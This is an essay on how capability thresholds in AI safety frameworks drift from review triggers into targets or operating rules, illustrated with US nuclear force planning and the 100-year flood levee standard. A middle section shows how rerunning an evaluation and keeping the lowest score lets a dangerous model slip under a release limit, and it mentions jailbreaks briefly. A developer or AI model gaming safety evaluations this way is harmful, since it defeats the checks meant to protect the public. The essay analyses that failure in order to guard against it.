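# How capability thresholds for AI safeguards become targets and operating rules

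## What a threshold is for and how its use can change

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which its developer must add safeguards or make some further decision. OpenAI included such thresholds in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in late 2023. It graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It committed to releasing only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and to continuing development only of those that scored high or below. It also had to protect the weights of any model that scored high, which are the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. The same scale therefore determined how strong the protection had to be, whether customers got the model and whether work on it continued, although a level that suits one of these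 decisions may not suit the others.

A threshold's use changes when people apply it to a different decision from the one it was set for. This happened in US nuclear planning and flood protection long before AI thresholds existed.

### Four jobs for one number

An engineer designing a levee uses the river height it must hold back as a sizing criterion, to decide how much to build. A number can also trigger a review, as when a doctor refers a patient whose blood test is above a certain level to a specialist, who may find nothing wrong. It can be an operating rule, a limit on action that people apply from day to day, such as the maximum weight for trucks crossing a bridge. It can also be a target, a value that people try to reach or to stay just short of.

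The right value for a threshold depends on the decision it triggers. Suppose a developer tests its models on 100 problems in laboratory biology, and its experts believe that a model scoring about 60 could give real help to someone making a dangerous pathogen. The developer might sensibly start a review at 40, because a review takes only a few weeks of specialists' time, a missed warning could do far more harm, and models improve between tests. Blocking a harmless model from release is expensive, so for that decision the developer might choose 50. That still leaves a margin of ten points for errors in the test and for users who find better prompts than the testers did.

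The security team needs a third figure, because safeguards may take a year to build and must hold for next year's models. If the developer expects those models to score 75, the team should design for 75. A score of 50 makes little sense as a target. A team that removes hazardous knowledge from a model wants the lowest score it can get, a team selling to drug companies wants high scores on legitimate problems, and a model at 49 is hardly safer than one at 51. If staff aim for 49 anyway, every model the company ships will be at the edge of the margin, where only a few were before.

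### If-then commitments

Most capability thresholds are the "if" in an if-then commitment. The developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay release or further development if they are not ready. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example. The "if", called a tripwire capability, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

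The "then" has two parts. The developer may offer the model only where a determined user reliably fails to get such advice. This is hard because users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even store it.

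If-then commitments appeal partly for a political reason: people who expect the capability soon and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same promise, because it requires little until the "if" comes true. They also help companies plan. A company that expects to reach the threshold in a given number of years can hire security staff on that schedule. An if-then commitment therefore uses one threshold from the start to trigger safeguards, limit release and guide how much protection to build, though the same level may not suit all three purposes.

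The ideal test of the weapons tripwire would give novices a model and ask them to build a weapon, which no one can responsibly do. Developers have mostly asked models questions about chemistry and biology instead. These questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly is probably far from the tripwire, but a model that does well may or may not be near it. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed backing up the easy tests with "limit evals", the hardest evaluations that anyone could run in practice. For example, the model could guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon.

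A pass mark on an easy test makes a good trigger for review. It can also provide a buffer if the developer acts when a model seems close to the threshold, without waiting for proof. The pass mark is much weaker as evidence that a model is dangerous, and a company that stopped all training because a model reached it would be using the same number for a new purpose.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, recognizes part of this problem. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates two kinds of threshold that are used in sequence. An "enabling capability" threshold marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without further safeguards. Meta's example is PhD-level biology. A model that crosses this threshold needs closer assessment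 and perhaps stronger protection. The second threshold, for acceptable training or deployment, applies to the model together with its safeguards. To decide whether a release is acceptable, the developer considers the model's capability, how well the safeguards work and how well society could withstand misuse.

The enabling threshold triggers a review, and the acceptable-deployment threshold limits an action. Someone who treats the enabling threshold as a ban skips the review it is meant to trigger.

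The limit can also change while its wording stays the same. A developer may judge acceptable risk against conditions on a fixed date, or it may count only the risk its model adds to that of tools already available. A fixed baseline holds back a careful company when its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. Counting only added risk allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total keeps growing, though no single model crosses the threshold.

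### Why developers measure ability and not harm

Capability thresholds are a compromise between risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm itself, and thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Risk thresholds seem more natural but are hard to set for AI. Aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have long records of how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains, and a model may fail in ways nobody has seen, with effects that depend on how people and institutions respond. A risk threshold also requires someone to state how much harm is acceptable, which engineers cannot settle among themselves. Computing power is far easier to measure but is only loosely related to danger.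 By February 2025, capability thresholds were the most common kind in company frameworks.

A capability score is thus a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for something hard to measure. It leaves out everything beyond the model, including how the model is released and how defenses change. Two models with the same score pose different risks if one runs behind its developer's monitoring and anyone can download the other. In Karnofsky's example, a model might be very skilled at fraud, but the first incidents could lead banks to improve their detection before losses grew large. The score may also misstate the model's ability, because poor prompting can understate it and memorized answers can inflate it.

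These gaps do limited damage while the score only triggers a review, since the reviewers can look at the missing facts, but they matter a great deal once the decision depends on the score alone.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two observations from the 1970s describe what happens to proxies when decisions depend on them. The British economist Charles Goodhart made one of them while advising the Bank of England. Central banks had begun to set targets for the growth of the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975, many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) being struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

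At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes", a line that appears in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He meant it as a throwaway joke and said he had based it on only limited observation. Steele (1999) adds in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularities the law concerns are genuine rather than coincidental, but that they held under the institutions of their time and need not hold under others.

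Goodhart also saw a change of use firsthand. In *Whither Now?* (1997), he recalls that in the mid-1970s he saw the benefit of publishing a forecast for money growth but would not advocate a rigid rule. The Conservative government that took office in 1979 then made a numerical target for £M3, a broad measure of money, central to its strategy. The Bank warned that the link between £M3 and incomes was too unreliable for this, but ministers published the target without caveats. In the summer of 1980, the authorities lifted a control on bank deposits, and business that had bypassed the banks to avoid it returned. £M3 rose by nearly 5 percent in a month, more than double the Bank's forecast, but incomes did not surge. High interest rates and a strong pound brought inflation down at about the pace the government wanted, even though £M3 pointed to higher inflation in those years.

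The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a quantitative indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his cases was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where contractors' earnings depended on pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but in Texarkana the scores lost their meaning and the teaching got worse. He took such cases seriously as evidence, though he described the evidence as predominantly anecdotal.

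Under Goodhart's law, the link between a measure and the thing it tracks can fail once the measure is used for control. This can happen without any cheating, as it did when British depositors and banks lawfully rearranged their business. The law gives reason to expect that AI test scores will follow dangerous ability less closely once release depends on them. Campbell's law is about people with a stake in the number, who distort both the number and the work behind it. It gives reason to expect pressure on the testers too, and safety work that drifts toward whatever lowers the score. The best-known version of the idea is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's from 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her wording is narrower than Goodhart's in one respect, because it mentions only targets, and a limit or an operating rule also exerts control even if nobody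 calls it a target.

Neither law covers the case in which the measure stays accurate and no one manipulates it. Suppose the security team from the invented example needs a figure to design for, so it borrows the review trigger of 40 and builds protection fit for a model that scores 40. That protection will be too weak for next year's model. The team used a number meant for deciding when to review as a guide to how much protection to build. Secret questions and outside testers would help against gaming, but they wouldn't help here, because the team needs a different number.

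### Passing by repetition

Gaming can be so mild that the people doing it would not call it gaming. Suppose any model that scores below the release limit of 50 can be released without extra safeguards. One model has a true score of 52, meaning the average it would get over a very large number of tests, so it should have safeguards. Each test has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 points.

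The limit lies half a standard deviation below the true score, so one test passes the model about 31 percent of the time. Now let the developer run five independent tests and keep the most favorable result, which here is the lowest. The model fails only if all five scores come out at 50 or above:

chance that the best of five passes = 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84

Choosing the lowest of five scores raises the model's chance of avoiding safeguards from 31 percent to 84 percent, with no change in the model, the test or the limit. That lowest score will average about 47, which looks comfortably below the limit. The increase comes from choosing among the results rather than from the extra testing, because a developer that averaged the same five results would pass the model only about 13 percent of the time.

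This can also happen without bad faith. A team that fixes some fault in the test setup after each disappointing result, reruns the test and stops at the first pass has the same 84 percent chance of passing within five attempts. Real repeat tests share some of their errors, so the chance would be somewhere between 31 and 84 percent. A wider safety margin helps. With the limit at 44, this model would pass a single test about 2 percent of the time and at least one of five tests about 11 percent of the time. But whoever picks the limit has to know how many attempts will count, and a limit chosen for a single test gives much less protection once staff aim to get under it.

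### Judging a change of use

Using a threshold for a new purpose is not necessarily a mistake. To judge the change, we need to know what the threshold originally decided, who began using it for something else, and how that happened. A company may rewrite its policy openly, a legislature may copy a company's number into law, or staff may gradually develop a habit that no one approved. We also need to know the result, which is often hard to separate from what would have happened anyway, as the British inflation figures show. The reasons for the new use matter too, and they can be strong. People already know the existing number, a replacement may take years to negotiate, and in the meantime a rough limit that everyone accepts may protect better than none.

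## The assured-destruction criterion in US nuclear planning

When Robert McNamara became US defense secretary in 1961, he found that the armed services' requests for nuclear weapons had no inherent limit. Michael Krepon's *Assured Destruction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) reports that the Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000 Minutemen, its new land-based intercontinental missiles. Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, a review of a book by two of McNamara's aides, describes the service leaders' basic idea as "more of everything". Late in 1964 the services proposed spending more than $46 billion over five years on nuclear forces and on defenses against Soviet ones. McNamara recommended a little under $27 billion and had to justify the lower figure.

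In 1962 McNamara told NATO ministers in Athens that the main objective in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's military forces. That objective set no upper limit on weapons purchases, because the Soviet Union could respond to each US increase by building more sites for the United States to hit.

Spending to protect Americans was just as open-ended. McNamara worked through the costs in *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a top-secret Department of Defense memo to President Johnson dated December 3, 1964. If the United States spent $20 billion on shelters, missile defenses and other protection, 54 percent of Americans would survive a Soviet first strike on their cities. Another $10 billion would raise that share to 62 percent, but the Soviet Union could cancel the gain with about 250 improved missiles costing perhaps $6 billion. A further $10 billion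 would raise it to 68 percent, and about $5 billion of Soviet missiles would cancel that gain too. To be sure of saving 80 percent, the United States would have to outspend the Soviet Union by about four to one.

### A limit on purchases

McNamara defined "assured destruction" as the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a viable society even after a well-executed surprise attack on US forces. He called the ability to reduce harm to the United States "damage limitation". He wanted to meet the assured-destruction requirement in full, and he proposed to weigh each damage-limitation program against its cost. Once the assured-destruction requirement was met, anyone who asked for more offensive weapons would have to show that they limited damage.

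The assured-destruction requirement needed a numerical threshold, but in August 1963 *Comments on Department of Defense Draft Memorandum* (The President and the Bomb, 1963) still defined it as the ability to kill "a sufficient fraction" of the Soviet population and destroy a sufficient fraction of Soviet industry. By December 1964, McNamara had settled on about 25 percent of the population and more than two-thirds of industrial capacity.

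Later writers usually quote lower figures of 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, gave these figures in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* summarizes. Krepon treats them as a later, slight reduction of the original. Other statements of the criterion include figures of 30 percent of the population, or 150 cities.

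None of these figures rested on evidence about what Soviet leaders would tolerate. McNamara conceded in the memo that the question "cannot be answered precisely" and offered his percentages as a reasonable assumption. Enthoven and Smith likewise called the criterion a judgment by the secretary, which the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted.

McNamara did have an estimate of how damage grew with the number of weapons. His analysts assumed that each warhead had the force of one megaton (a million tons of TNT), that each reached a Soviet city, and that US planners targeted cities so as to kill as many people as possible. They used a projected 1970 Soviet population of 240 million with little protection from fallout. The first three columns of the table below are the analysts' figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

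| Warheads delivered | Population killed | Industry destroyed | Added population killed per 100 extra warheads | Added industry destroyed per 100 extra warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 50% | 11 points | 50 points |
| 200 | 19% | 65% | 8 points | 15 points |
| 400 | 28% | 74% | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 800 | 39% | 77% | 2.75 points | 0.75 points |
| 1,200 | 45% | 79% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
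| 1,600 | 49% | 80% | 1 point | 0.25 points |

The curve flattens because the first warheads go to the largest cities. The hundred biggest Soviet cities held 24 percent of the people and 64 percent of the industry. Beyond about 850 warheads, each additional one would fall on a town of fewer than 20,000 people. Enthoven and Smith's later estimates start higher, with 100 warheads killing 15 percent of the population and destroying 59 percent of industry, but they show the same diminishing returns.

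If damage rises linearly between the table's entries, the United States would need about 240 delivered warheads to destroy two-thirds of Soviet industry and about 330 to kill a quarter of the population. Four hundred warheads therefore more than met the 1964 criterion. Under the later version, 100 warheads were enough to meet the industrial condition, so the population condition almost entirely determined how many were needed. If the Soviet Union built fallout shelters for everyone, 400 warheads would kill 21 percent of the population instead of 28, and the United States would need about 560 to kill a quarter.

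The curve showed that each additional increase in warheads would add less destruction, but it did not show where McNamara should stop. An attack with 800 warheads instead of 400 would still kill another 26 million people, and nothing in the table shows that a Soviet leader would be indifferent to that. McNamara needed the percentages to set a limit, and he chose them by his own judgment.

He also had to get from warheads delivered to missiles bought. Some missiles would not be ready to fire, a Soviet first strike would destroy others on the ground, some would malfunction, and Soviet defenses might stop a few more. Take an invented force of 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, of which 90 percent are ready, 70 percent of those survive, 80 percent of the survivors work and 90 percent of those get through:

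1,000 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 454 warheads delivered

That force meets the criterion. If only 35 percent of it survives the first strike, it delivers about 227 warheads and falls short. A service that wanted more missiles could therefore accept McNamara's percentages and argue for more pessimistic assumptions about survival. Cautious assumptions did enlarge the force. Richard Walker, an Air Force colonel who had worked on the nuclear target staff, argued in his monograph *Strategic Target Planning* (1983) that they gave the United States a good deal of damage-limiting capability that nobody had deliberately designed into its forces.

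The criterion was most useful for comparing weapons. McNamara compared the cost of attacking about 150 Soviet cities, which held a quarter of the population and two-thirds of the industry, with each kind of weapon alone. It would cost $2.6 billion with Minutemen, $4 billion with Polaris submarine missiles, and $1.8 billion with existing B-52 bombers carrying a new short-range missile. The new bomber the Air Force wanted would cost at least $6 billion, and $16 billion or more if Soviet air defenses improved. The missiles he had already authorized could kill 105 million people even after absorbing a first strike, and the whole bomber force would add only 10 to 15 million deaths. He decided not to go ahead with the new bomber but kept the option open.

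These calculations did not alone determine the number of missiles. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, later wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 Minutemen because Congress would find that number acceptably large, and that McNamara could not have demonstrated a strategic need for it. William Kaufmann, who helped write the Athens speech, said in a 1996 interview quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* that the criterion "was a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily." McNamara's staff also planned for bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to deliver 400 megatons separately, which allowed about three times what the table required.

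The assured-destruction criterion helped limit the number of missiles, but the number of warheads still grew. Minuteman stayed at 1,000, far below what the Air Force had asked for. But McNamara's recommendations for fiscal 1968 to 1972 provided for several separately aimed warheads on each of 400 Minutemen and on the missiles of 31 submarines (McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*).

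### From a budget test to a doctrine about cities

McNamara measured the force by assuming that the United States would fire it at cities, but he did not recommend using it that way. In the same Department of Defense memo, he wrote that if deterrence failed, leaders would have to choose "how our forces should actually be targeted" to reduce damage to the United States. He argued that firing everything at Soviet cities would be a poor choice because the additional destruction fell off quickly beyond 400 warheads, and the rest might be more useful against Soviet forces.

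Harold Brown, then secretary of the Air Force, pressed the same distinction on McNamara in 1967. Destroying Soviet population and industry would be "our poorest choice" in the war he was considering (Brown, in *Memorandum From the Secretary of the Air Force*). He thought the United States would do better to hold that threat in reserve and use its forces to limit Soviet strikes on American cities. He added that a force planned for that purpose could differ greatly from one McNamara had sized for assured destruction.

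McNamara put the percentages and damage estimates in his public annual statements to Congress, while the war plans stayed secret. In a 1968 book he called assured destruction the "very essence of the whole deterrence concept". Henry Rowen, a former Pentagon official, writes in the introduction to *Getting MAD* (Sokolski 2004), a collection of historical essays, that officials had described assured destruction as a capability and not as a plan for operations. By the mid-1960s, however, many people had turned it into "mutual assured destruction", or MAD, which Rowen reduces to two rules: aim at people instead of weapons, and do not defend against the other side's weapons.

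McNamara's Pentagon had set a number to guide weapons purchases, but commentators now took it as a description of how the United States would fight. Charles Fairbanks, another contributor to Sokolski's volume, argues that the Defense Department and successive presidents let this impression stand, although mutual assured destruction (MAD) never became US strategy in practice. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*, McNamara left the war plan unchanged, and people who wanted to limit US forces rallied around assured destruction.

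The public reading had some basis, though. McNamara justified the criterion by its effect on Soviet leaders, and a threat to destroy a society deters its leaders only if they think it might be carried out. He could hardly publish the figures as proof of deterrence and add that he would probably do something else. The ambiguity was useful to him in both roles and gave outsiders little reason to separate them.

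### Damage percentages in the war plan

The change inside the war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), is harder to trace because the government has never declassified a complete version. The SIOP assigned US nuclear weapons to targets. By late 1962 it gave the president five large options built from three groups of targets: nuclear forces, other military forces, and urban and industrial areas. Only the fifth option, a retaliatory one, combined all three.

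In June 1964 the Joint Staff, which works for the heads of the armed services, reviewed the guidance for the war plan. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group, published the review after a declassification request. In it, planners considered what they would need "to destroy the USSR and China as viable societies". They thought the guidance's existing goals for the Soviet Union were enough, including destroying 70 percent of its industrial floor space. This percentage was an objective of the war plan that the people choosing targets were meant to achieve.

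The assured-destruction criterion was hard to apply to China. The Joint Staff considered a requirement to kill 30 percent of all Chinese, which it put at 212 million people, and concluded that this would take an "exorbitant weight of effort" because 84 percent of the population lived in rural areas. Beyond the 30 largest cities, the effect of each additional weapon fell rapidly. Existing guidance called for destroying 50 cities and 70 percent of industrial floor space. The staff proposed to relax this to 30 cities, 30 percent of the urban population and 50 percent of floor space, and judged that after such losses China would "no longer be a viable nation".

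By the staff's own population figures, 30 percent of city dwellers was about 5 percent of all Chinese people, or some 34 million. The first standard for destroying Chinese society was about six times the second. The staff had worked out how much damage US weapons could efficiently do and changed its definition of a viable society to match, though it had found no new evidence about how much damage a society could survive. McNamara had used the same kind of flattening curve to decide when to stop buying weapons.

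The review also raised the possibility of using population loss as the "primary yardstick" for measuring the destruction of enemy society, with industrial damage a secondary concern. The Archive's editors do not know whether planners adopted this approach.

The guidance separately called for a 90 percent chance of severe damage to most individual targets and a 95 percent chance for the most important nuclear targets. If each warhead has a 70 percent chance of severely damaging its target, independently of the others, two warheads raise the chance to 91 percent and three to about 97 percent. A planner therefore needs two warheads to meet the first standard and three to meet the second. The Joint Staff admitted that such high requirements might not be an economical use of weapons. The historian Lynn Eden has shown that the planners' estimates also left out fire, and so understated the damage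 each weapon would do to a city.

The 1974 employment guidance redefined the assured-destruction test around Soviet military power, political control and the ability to recover after a war, according to Keith Payne, a strategist and former defense official who quotes passages from it (Payne (2023), in *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for “Tripolar” Deterrence*). Accounts of the guidance often add a numerical goal of destroying 70 percent of the industry the Soviet Union would need to recover. The passages Payne quotes don't contain that figure, so it is weaker evidence than the 70 percent of floor space in the 1964 review.

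### Whether the criterion shaped the targeting

The resemblance between the two sets of numbers suggests that the war plan drew on McNamara's budget test. William Burr, the historian who edits the National Security Archive collection, sees McNamara's "fingerprints" in the language of the 1964 review, especially in the precise figures for destroying China. This is plausible, since the plan's designers knew what the secretary cared about and "viable society" was also his phrase.

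The dates count against the stronger claim that McNamara's percentages led planners to target cities. *Declassified Cold War Files Show Disturbing Nuclear Targeting of Population Centers* (Common Dreams, 2015) describes a study of targets for 1959 by the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force and later the land-based missiles. The study listed 1,200 cities and included "population" among its targets. The first SIOP, from 1960, already combined military and urban-industrial targets in one massive strike (Burr, *The Creation of SIOP-62*, 2004). *335 Million Dead* (National Security Archive, 2019) reports an estimate from the early 1960s that the smaller, ready part of the US force would hit 199 Soviet cities and cause casualties among 56 percent of the urban population. All of this came before McNamara fixed his percentages. Even the 70 percent goal for floor space was in the guidance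 by June 1964, six months before he sent Johnson the memo that cited "more than two-thirds" of industry.

The war planners may also have influenced the criterion. When McNamara defined assured destruction in that memo, he quoted the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had written of destroying the Soviet Union and its European satellites "as national societies". Both the budget analysts and the war planners measured an attack by the share of a country it destroyed, a habit inherited from the bombing campaigns of the Second World War.

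The way planners assigned weapons is even stronger evidence that assured destruction was not their operating rule. That rule would have required a few hundred delivered warheads, aimed mostly at cities. In 1969 planners assigned only 11 percent of strategic forces to the urban-industrial task, and the smallest option in the war plan (the SIOP) sent about 1,750 weapons against Soviet nuclear forces. Burr calls assured destruction "antithetical to the SIOP" for this reason. McNamara later said that he and the president could have cut back the options in a crisis, but conceded that he "never did modify the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives".

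On this evidence, planners were using damage percentages as objectives before McNamara set the assured-destruction criterion, and they continued to aim most of their weapons at military targets afterward. He may well have influenced how they described the destruction of a society, but there is no evidence in the records that he caused them to plan for it.

### What followed

James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, argued in his report for fiscal 1975 that deterrence based on assured destruction could fail, because a huge attack on the Soviet Union was not a believable answer to a small attack on the United States. The main problem he saw, in a passage Walker quotes, was "not having sufficient options between massive response and doing nothing". He wanted responses that were in some proportion to the provocation and had a chance of ending the fighting before it became a general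 war.

This failing differs from the one Goodhart's law describes. The damage estimates could be entirely sound and still not help a president decide how to respond to a limited attack, because they covered only the largest retaliation the country might need. Schlesinger added limited options for use in war, but he kept a protected reserve for assured destruction and continued to use the old criterion to size it.

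It is less clear how far the criterion was to blame for the missing options. The war plan had consisted of enormous strikes from the start, and the National Security Archive found that it was still built around five major options under President Nixon. Kennedy's administration had tried to make it more flexible before assured destruction became the official measure. The criterion probably did harm indirectly, because once officials could show that the force was adequate by one measure, they had less reason to ask whether a president could use it sensibly. William Odom, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff, writes in Sokolski's volume that the metric "soon became a dogma". When he examined the war plan in 1977, he concluded that it aimed at maximum damage "without regard to the political context".

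Odom also found that Schlesinger's remedy had barely taken effect. Officers on the Joint Staff told him they could not get political guidance for designing limited options, so they picked six to eight small sets of targets and prepared strikes of perhaps a dozen weapons on each. Odom could not see how a dozen nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union would bring anything but a quick, massive reply. When Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, visited the Strategic Air Command and asked what it planned for ten or thirty days into a war, its commander and staff had no answer.

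Some critics add that the criterion held back useful technology. Fairbanks argues that MAD blunted calls for more accurate weapons, which a force aimed at cities hardly needs. This argument has some merit, but McNamara's December 1964 memo, which set the criterion, is evidence against the strong form of it. In the memo, he recommended a guidance program and a new re-entry vehicle that together were expected to halve the Minuteman II's average miss distance. He cited the missile's improved ability to destroy hardened targets as a reason.

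Target lists grew along with the arsenal, and again assured destruction played little part. American intelligence kept finding Soviet nuclear installations, planners added them to the list, and the longer list raised the number of warheads the Pentagon said it required. The National Security Archive attributes this cycle to the priority planners gave to attacking Soviet nuclear forces and the high level of damage they demanded against each target. A consistent policy of assured destruction would have broken the cycle, because the number of large Soviet cities was not rising, but the resulting war plan would have consisted almost entirely of killing civilians.

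The criterion damaged allies' confidence in the United States. Washington had promised to use nuclear weapons first, if necessary, to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and it kept that policy throughout the Cold War. The promise was hard to reconcile with a public doctrine centered on destroying Soviet cities, since the Soviet Union would then destroy American ones. Some European leaders said they doubted the promise. But Europeans had worried about it since the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, years before McNamara had a criterion, and the growth of Soviet forces would have troubled them under any doctrine.

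The confusion lasted longest in the United States. In a paper for Brookings (2012), Payne complains that a generation of officials and commentators learned to calculate in this way how much was enough for deterrence, and that official assessments reflected the method well into the 1980s. He attributes the method's appeal to its apparent precision. McNamara had admitted in 1964 that his number was a judgment, but people who used it later did not always acknowledge this.

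### The dispute over civilian targeting

Payne and David Trachtenberg, another former defense official, argue that the popular view that US policy is mutual assured destruction has been wrong for decades. Trachtenberg (2023), in *Mischaracterizing U.S. Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, calls this view a myth and collects examples of it from the press of 2022.

Their best evidence is the official record since 1974. That year's guidance said the government did not intend "to target civilian population per se", excluded residential buildings as objectives, and told planners to make every reasonable effort to limit attacks near densely populated areas. Carter's 1980 directive called for methods of attack that would limit damage to cities. General Jasper Welch, a former deputy director of the target staff, said planners explicitly took residential areas off the list and would sometimes accept a less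 effective strike to avoid them. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all said the United States would not intentionally target civilians.

Payne also gives reasons for the policy beyond the law of war. In his view, Soviet leaders valued their military power and political control above all, so threatening those was more likely to deter them. A threat to destroy Soviet cities in defense of an ally was hard to believe because American cities would be destroyed in return. He acknowledges that cities are few and easy to hit, so targeting them keeps the required force small and cheap and removes much of the reason for an arms race. McNamara wanted similar advantages when he needed a reason to stop buying missiles.

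The record from the 1960s supports the claim much less. The earlier target study explicitly listed population, and the 1964 review discussed fatalities as a possible measure of success and proposed a percentage of Chinese city dwellers to kill. Trachtenberg does not deny that things were different then, and writes that McNamara's criteria "became the basis for U.S. nuclear planning throughout the 1960s". This is right about planning which weapons to buy, but mostly wrong about targeting plans, which put military targets first and assigned most of the weapons to them.

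After 1974 the argument depends on what "per se" excludes. The government still planned to destroy industry, much of which stood in or near cities, and it still kept an assured-destruction reserve. Killing people was not the stated purpose of such an attack, but planners would have known roughly how many would die. The intention matters in law and to many moral philosophers, and the documents are consistent enough that it seems unfair to dismiss it as insincere, but it made less difference to the expected number of deaths. A congressional study of a large US attack on the Soviet Union, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, reported government estimates that if people stayed where they were, between 20 and 40 percent of the Soviet population would die, a range that includes McNamara's 25 percent.

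## The one-percent flood standard and levee building

In US flood protection, a standard chosen for insurance maps came to determine the height of levees, and the records document this change more fully than the one in the nuclear war plan. The standard is the one-percent-annual-chance flood, which a river has a 1 in 100 chance of equaling or exceeding in any year. Most people know it as the 100-year flood, a name that wrongly suggests one such flood per century.

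The National Flood Insurance Program uses this flood to draw a line on its maps. Inside the line, owners with federally backed mortgages must buy flood insurance, and new buildings must stand at or above the level the water would reach. A house at the edge of the zone has a 99 percent chance of escaping the flood in any one year. Over a 30-year mortgage, its chance of flooding at least once is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

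Houses on lower ground inside the line are more likely to flood. For comparison, a 500-year flood has a 0.2 percent chance of occurring each year and about a 6 percent chance over 30 years.

### Why the program chose one percent

Private insurers retreated from flood coverage after the great Mississippi flood of 1927, according to *Troubled Waters* (Knowles and Kunreuther, 2014). Congress created the federal program in 1968 to offer insurance, control building in flood-prone areas and reduce spending on disaster relief. It gave the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) five years to identify areas with special flood hazards, but there was no agreed standard for which areas qualified. In 1969, HUD asked the University of Chicago to convene experts, who recommended the one-percent flood as an initial standard. HUD adopted it by rule in 1971, according to the National Research Council's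 *Levees and the National Flood Insurance Program* (2013), a review that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) requested.

Before the insurance program existed, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Tennessee Valley Authority already used the 100-year flood, but mainly to advise towns on where to build. They designed their dams and levees for much larger floods. The Corps used the "standard project flood", which would result from the most severe combination of weather and river conditions reasonably characteristic of a region. When the two agencies began to advise towns in the 1950s and 1960s, they wanted a smaller flood that suited land-use planning and meant more to individuals. Michael Robinson of FEMA tells this history in a background paper for the Association of State Floodplain Managers Foundation's *Reducing Flood Losses* (2004).

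The experts who advised HUD chose the 100-year flood as a compromise. They thought it was likely enough and costly enough to be worth protecting against, and they hoped an intermediate level would alert planners and owners to the effects of even larger floods.

### How the line became a design height

When contractors began drawing the maps, they found levees that had already held back what people took to be a 100-year flood. Local communities and the contractors asked why the land behind these levees should count as a flood zone. After the same question came up in congressional hearings in 1973, the program's administrators agreed to remove such areas from the flood zone, apparently without writing a formal rule. They often accepted a levee because the federal government had built it or it had survived a large flood, and in many cases nobody inspected it.

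The exemption made sense as a mapping decision. The line was supposed to mark land with at least a 1 percent chance of flooding each year, and land behind a sound 100-year levee had a lower chance than that. But the exemption also gave towns a reason to build levees to exactly the 100-year level.

In 1977 the Corps told HUD that it could be imprudent to design urban levees for the one-percent flood, and senior engineering officials at HUD wanted the flood insurance program to recognize only levees built for the standard project flood. In 1980, a year after FEMA took over the program, its insurance administrator warned the agency's director that levee failure or overtopping played a part in about a third of all flood disasters, and recommended considering a higher standard. FEMA was also concerned that towns were building levees to the 100-year level "for the sole purpose of removing an area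 from the special flood hazard designation".

FEMA nevertheless kept the 100-year level when it wrote its accreditation rule, section 65.10 of Title 44 of the Code of Federal Regulations, published in August 1986. Accreditation is FEMA's recognition, for mapping purposes, that a levee protects against the one-percent flood. The rule, which the National Research Council reprints, requires a river levee to rise at least three feet above that flood's level, with an extra foot near bridges and other places that constrict the flow. This additional height, called freeboard, is a safety margin for errors in the flood estimate, waves, debris and other unknowns. A registered engineer must certify analyses of erosion, seepage, settling and drainage, or a federal agency that designs levees may certify the structure instead. The levee's owner must also have a maintenance plan.

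Under the rule, FEMA reviews a levee for accreditation only to decide which risk zone to put on the map. The review "shall not constitute a determination" of how the levee will perform in a flood, so accreditation does not prove that a town is safe. FEMA's *What Is a Levee* (2020) likewise describes accreditation as part of the agency's mapping work.

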